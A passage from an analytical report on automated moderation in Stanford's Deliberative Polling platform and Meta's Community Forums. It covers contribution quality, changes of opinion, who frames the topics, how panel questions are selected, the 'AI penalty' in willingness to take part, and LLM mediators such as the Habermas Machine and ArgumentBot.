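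So the model is about as useful as two research assistants and much cheaper, at less than $4 to rate a 45-minute discussion. It gave lower ratings than the humans did for examples and novelty, and higher ratings on the other two criteria. These differences matter little when comparing nudged contributions with others, because the same model rated both.

Quality barely changed. Contributions after a nudge scored 0.03 to 0.07 points higher than those after a skipped nudge. For 607 people who made both nudged and other contributions, the average differences were all within about 0.02 points of zero. The widest 95% range, for the use of examples, ran from −0.11 to +0.09. This comes much closer to showing equivalence than a finding of "no significant difference" alone would, because even the widest reported range is narrow.

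Around six in ten requests after a nudge would have come anyway, judging by the rate after skipped nudges. Those contributions dilute any effect on quality. If the contributions that nudges caused were 0.2 points worse, the average would fall by only about 0.08, and the data for the examples criterion can't rule out a drop of that size. But even 0.2 points would be small compared with that criterion's standard deviation of 1.36.

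Scores can also vary a lot without a change of moderator. The 2021 event, on climate change and voting systems, scored higher for examples and novelty than the North American and British rooms in Meta's 2022 forum on harassment in virtual reality, even though both events used the platform. Quality varied widely between rooms at the same event, too.

Nobody in this study scored a human-moderated discussion. Scoring transcripts from the Finnish Zoom and platform groups on the same four questions would be an easy next step, and would compare what people said instead of how satisfied they felt afterwards.

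### Influence and later voting

A well-educated participant could speak no longer than anyone else and still have more influence on the group. Kim's *Do the More Advantaged Dominate Deliberation?* (2025) addressed this problem by matching platform transcripts and participation data to the speakers' survey answers. Gelauff and colleagues (2026) explain that this made it possible to study how people's backgrounds relate to their participation and to opinion shift. It is a better test of domination than the averages for men and women in Japan, but a researcher would need the same records from human-led groups to draw any conclusions about moderators.

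In the largest American study of the platform's effects, the 2021 poll America in One Room: Climate and Energy, 962 people deliberated on the platform, while a separate control group of 661 only answered the surveys. The deliberators' views changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions. Fishkin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, also used a survey from about a year later, close to the 2022 midterm elections, to examine whether deliberation had made people more likely to vote according to their policy priorities. Comparing the two groups can show the effect of the whole event, including the briefing materials and the experts, but not whether a human moderator would have done better, because neither group had one.

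## What the findings mean for Meta's Community Forums and similar consultations

Meta organised the largest event the platform has hosted. The company calls its Deliberative Polls on technology policy Community Forums and runs them with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. It began in 2022 with a 257-person pilot on climate misinformation. Later that year it held a much larger forum on bullying in the metaverse (shared virtual-reality worlds), and it has since held four on AI. Two of these were about AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user as well as answering questions. Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta for the second, the Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents.

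| Forum | Countries | People assigned to rooms | People in published results | Scheduled room hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullying in the metaverse, December 2022 | 32 | 7,863 | Over 6,300 | 1,736 |
| Generative AI, October 2023 | 4 | 1,602 | 1,545 | 328 |
| AI agents, October 2024 | 5 | 911 | 887 | 178 |
| Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents, November 2025 | 2 | 535 | 503 | 88 |
| Frontier AI and wearables, November 2025 | 2 | 600 | 550 | 95 |

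Gelauff and colleagues count everyone whom the software assigned to at least one room, while published results usually cover only people who completed both the before and after surveys. The gap is 3% to 8% for the AI forums but about a fifth for the 2022 forum. Some of the gap may come from duplicate entries, as at the Finnish event, but the ratings leave out anyone who quit early.

Without the automated moderator, every scheduled room hour of the 2022 forum would have needed a human moderator. If each had worked five hours, the time scheduled for a typical participant, Meta would have needed about 350 moderators, trained to the same standard across 19 languages. It is hard to see how Meta could have held the forum with human moderators.

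The later forums were much smaller. The same calculation gives about 35 moderators for the Industry-Wide Forum and 19 for the wearables forum, the latter fewer than the 25 that a traditional poll of 300 people needs. Automation made these events cheaper, but people could have moderated them. Organisers of forums this size can therefore choose between automated and human moderation, and they should consider the Finnish trial, in which fewer people were satisfied with the platform than with a moderated Zoom call.

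### Ratings and changes of opinion

Participants liked the forums. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports ratings of 8 out of 10 or higher in all four countries of the 2023 forum. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports that, of the 319 Americans in the wearables forum, 87% found the event valuable and over 90% agreed that the platform gave everyone an opportunity to take part. The lab describes the platform as nudging people to speak, but a fault hid the nudges during the year of this forum, so that agreement apparently did not depend on them.

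However, 20% of participants agreed that the platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. That is a lot for software that expresses no views, and neutrality is the first requirement for a moderator in this method. Nudges that nobody saw can't explain the result. Participants may have been thinking of the on-screen arguments or the recorded prompts, both of which organisers prepare. Without human-moderated groups for comparison, we can't tell whether a human moderator would have seemed more neutral.

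Some opinions changed substantially in the 2023 forum. American support for letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user fell from 43.7% to 34.0%, while opposition rose from 35.7% to 51.8%. Support also fell in Brazil, Germany and Spain. But American support for allowing this if users were informed and could see and delete their history rose from 67.3% to 78.0%.

Participants also became more positive about AI. In all ten of the lab's national samples from 2023 to 2025, more people said after deliberating than before that AI had a positive impact on their lives. The increase ranged from 1.1 percentage points in South Africa to 11.8 in Turkey. The briefing was prepared with an AI company, which may have caused this shift, but deliberation didn't simply make people like the sponsor's products. Meta sells AI glasses, yet opposition among American participants to glasses that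 constantly process their surroundings and record automatically rose from 54.7% to 72.7%.

### Who sets the terms

Even if the software matched human moderators on every possible measure, organisers could conclude only that the groups talked as well as they would have with a human moderator. They still wouldn't know whether the groups had discussed the right question or read a fair briefing, since a speaking queue can be fair even when the agenda is slanted.

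Meta picks the topics, looking for issues that are significant and difficult, and that affect "an entire governance category, not just a single product". It also chose the four countries for the 2023 forum, all of which have many Meta users. One question for the 2024 forum was how AI agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences", which assumes that they should. Bacchi (2024), in *Citizens Assemblies and WPR*, argues that the framing of an issue always limits what a deliberative forum can recommend. Bacchi is writing about such forums in general, but the argument fits this question well. A human moderator wouldn't have removed that limit, because human moderators also keep groups to the agenda.

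Outsiders have more influence over the materials. Advisory committees vetted the briefings for the 2023 and wearables forums and supplied many of the experts. For the Industry-Wide Forum, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* lists the Collective Intelligence Project, the Center for Democracy and Technology and academics from two Indian institutions among those who checked the briefing. The choice of experts matters especially because Meta relies on the panellists to correct false statements, which neither the software nor a trained moderator does.

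Schritt (2025), in *The Futures of Deliberative Democracy*, makes a harsher criticism of mini-publics, which are small representative groups that deliberate on policy. Schritt calls them "consensus machines" that turn disagreement into something manageable and so protect existing power. Deliberative Polls don't seek consensus, so the label doesn't fit them very well, but the criticism about power is harder to dismiss when a company sets the question and decides what to do with the answer.

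The organisers have a similar worry. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, from Stanford CDDRL, the research centre that houses the lab, warns that companies pursuing profit may overlook ordinary people's ethical concerns. The forums are meant to make those concerns visible.

In *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, the lab and Meta also announced several changes in response to feedback. Meta promised to disclose more about how it uses the results and to support independent researchers who study the data. The lab planned calls to tell past participants what had come of their input. Meta's AI specialists began working with the lab on ways to use AI in deliberation. Independent research is probably the best answer to the critics. The work on AI tools could make the problem worse, because it gives Meta influence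 over the deliberation process as well as the topic.

A forum's framing can also affect work well outside the company that considered its results. *DeliberationBench* (2026) uses results from four American Deliberative Polls, on topics including human–AI interaction, as a benchmark for how language models influence people's views. If a briefing tilted a poll's results, the benchmark would count the same tilt in a language model's influence as desirable.

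### What the companies did with the results

Meta's clearest example of a product change is its decision to offer mute assist, a form of automatic speech detection, to creators on Horizon, its virtual-reality platform. The company says the metaverse forum "played a direct role" in that decision.

The record on AI is thinner. When Meta released the 2023 results, it wrote in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) that its teams were reviewing them to help plan future work. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* and *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* name no product changes, though the first links participants' support for personalised agents to the company's own vision of "personal superintelligence". Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said that participants' views underscored the importance of the company's focus on security, privacy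 and safeguards, which suggests agreement with existing priorities more than a change in them.

The forums may still have had an effect. Meta says they often address long-term questions and one result can influence several decisions over time. But this makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company acted on the findings or just quoted the ones it liked. The Finnish participants discussed four specific initiatives that were before parliament, so anybody could later compare their views with what parliament did. A company could allow a similar check by publishing each main finding alongside its decision and reasons. The 2026 Industry-Wide Forum, which Alice Siu said more companies would join, would be a good place to start doing this.

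### From hundreds of questions to about ten

The rooms in a large forum produce far more questions than a panel can answer. In one session of the 2023 forum, they submitted 293 questions, and a human moderator chose the 11 that went to the experts. Even these "automated" forums therefore depended on one person's judgment at an important step.

*Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to audit how questions are chosen for a panel and applies it to 12 past panels, four of them from Meta's forums. Two of its authors work at Meta. The audit uses justified representation, a fairness standard from voting theory. If people submit *n* questions and the panel has time for *k*, any group of at least *n* ÷ *k* people with similar interests deserves one question that serves them.

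Nobody had asked participants which questions they wanted, so the researchers inferred their preferences from the text of the questions. They used a language model to turn each question into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measured how similar the embeddings were. They assumed that people value a question more if it resembles their own, and that they value a short list of questions as much as the one on it that most resembles their own.

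The audit then looks for neglected groups. It takes a submitted question and a level of similarity, and counts the people for whom that question exceeds the level but nothing on the short list does. After trying every question and every relevant level, it uses the largest such group to calculate a score:

*score = size of the largest neglected group × k ÷ n*

A score below 1 passes, and lower is better. With 293 questions for 11 places, a group of 27 people deserves a question. The moderator's list scored 2.23, which means it neglected a group of about 60, more than twice that size.

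| Meta panel | Questions submitted | Questions asked | Moderator's list | Random list | Average GPT-4o list | Best list of original questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, first | 293 | 11 | 2.23 | 1.27 | 1.05 | 0.26 |
| 2023, second | 272 | 9 | 0.83 | 1.20 | 1.05 | 0.27 |
| 2024, first | 164 | 8 | 1.27 | 1.20 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| 2024, second | 175 | 10 | 0.80 | 1.27 | 0.79 | 0.29 |

Moderators failed the test in six of the 12 panels, although three of those scores were below 1.05. They still beat random selection in nine panels. De and colleagues conclude that lists written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, consistently outperform human selection, but their averages support this less strongly. The typical GPT-4o list scored better than the moderator's in ten panels but clearly worse in the second 2023 panel. GPT-4o's list scored better in every panel only when the researchers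 generated 100 lists and kept the best.

The best results for all four Meta panels came from an optimisation program that chose among participants' original questions. The program optimises the same score the audit uses, so it was bound to do well. A moderator may have had other aims, such as choosing questions the experts could answer clearly. De and colleagues also haven't asked participants whether similarity to their own question captures what they want to hear about.

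The audit is also limited because it counts each submitted question as one person. The published results of the 2023 forum cover 1,545 participants, so most had no question of their own among the 293. A list could represent the submitted questions perfectly and still miss what those people wanted to know.

The platform now lets an administrator produce a list of either original questions or AI-written summaries within minutes, so participants can go straight to the plenary session. Original questions seem the better default because they scored better in Meta's large panels and participants can recognise their own words. The main drawback is that finding the best combination may take too long during a live event with hundreds of questions.

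### The AI penalty

Meta describes the platform as "AI-moderated", although it runs the rooms mostly by fixed rules. That description could discourage people from taking part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, tested the effect of such descriptions in a preregistered survey experiment with 1,850 people in Germany.

Each person read descriptions of six tasks in running a deliberation, chosen at random from 12, including fact-checking, summarising and detecting disruption. The researchers attributed three of the tasks to AI and three to humans, again at random. People were less willing to join a deliberation when AI performed the task, and they expected the deliberation to be of lower quality. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this the "AI penalty". People who saw AI as risky reacted more negatively, while those who saw more benefits in it reacted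 more favourably.

Nobody in the experiment used the Stanford platform, and its developers deliberately keep AI away from several of the tasks tested. The result is therefore little evidence of how people feel after an hour in a discussion room, but better evidence of how they might respond to an invitation to take part.

This matters most when the topic is AI. If people who distrust AI decline to join an "AI-moderated" discussion, the sample will be too favourable to AI. Weighting it by age, gender and education wouldn't necessarily correct this. Comparing participants with the control group in the 2023 forum wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the control group had also expressed interest in taking part. About 60% of the 2023 participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, which may mean that the forum attracted people comfortable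 with the technology. Organisers could reduce the risk by telling people that a timed queue and group votes run the discussion, which is also more accurate than calling it "AI-moderated".

### Models that write and argue

The 2020 comparison covered software that decides whose turn it is to speak. Newer systems take part in the discussion itself, and their effects could be quite different.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built one of the best-known examples, the Habermas Machine. Participants write down their opinions, and a language model drafts possible group statements. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system returns the draft that wins this simulated vote. Participants can then criticise the statement and get a revised version. The researchers found that people preferred these statements to those written by human mediators.

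This result is stronger than parity, but it concerns a different job. A Deliberative Polling moderator must not summarise the group's position or push for consensus. A mediator that writes a common statement does both, and it can misrepresent a participant's view, which a countdown timer can't do. The equal speaking time found in Japan is not evidence about that risk, nor does the popularity of a model's statements show that it would run a balanced discussion.

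ArgumentBot, which adds missing arguments to a text chat, is closer to the Stanford platform. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) reports two randomised experiments on the bot, with 1,786 and 2,611 people. Groups of four or five discussed AI in healthcare for ten minutes. At three set times, a language model compared the chat with a list of arguments drawn from a survey of 66 experts, and the bot posted one that nobody had mentioned.

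The bot worked only partly as intended. In the first experiment, groups with the bot raised an average of 16.2 different arguments, compared with 14.7 in groups without it, but participation became no more balanced. In the second experiment, people in most of the groups with the bot felt that the discussion represented different views less well and that they had less opportunity to contribute. Labelling the bot as AI made no significant difference to the number of arguments, so the AI penalty may matter more when people decide whether to join than during the discussion.

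The platform's nudges leave it to participants to raise neglected arguments. The results that Vuk and colleagues report are a reason not to have the platform raise those arguments itself until somebody tests that in a Deliberative Poll. Before the wearables forum, 56.5% of the American participants used a chatbot that answered questions about the briefing. The Japanese study covered neither this chatbot nor the nudges.

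Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026), in *Rules Before Oracles*, accept the Habermas Machine result but argue that a binding public process shouldn't use an AI mediator whose reasoning nobody can reconstruct, however well it performs. They compare such a mediator to a vote count that is accurate but impossible to audit. They want voters to be able to see exactly why a system showed them one argument and not another.

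In simulations, a published rule for choosing arguments came within 0.035, on a scale from 0 to 1, of the best possible coverage of the available reasons. The small gap partly reflects an easy test, because random choice did about as well when every simulated author gave proper reasons. The rule did better than random choice when some authors gave no reasons.

The objection is weaker for Community Forums because they aren't binding. But a company that asks the public for advice still needs people to trust the process. A participant who suspects the speaking queue is unfair can at least check it against a published rule. To check a group statement written by a model, the participant would have to compare it with what people said.
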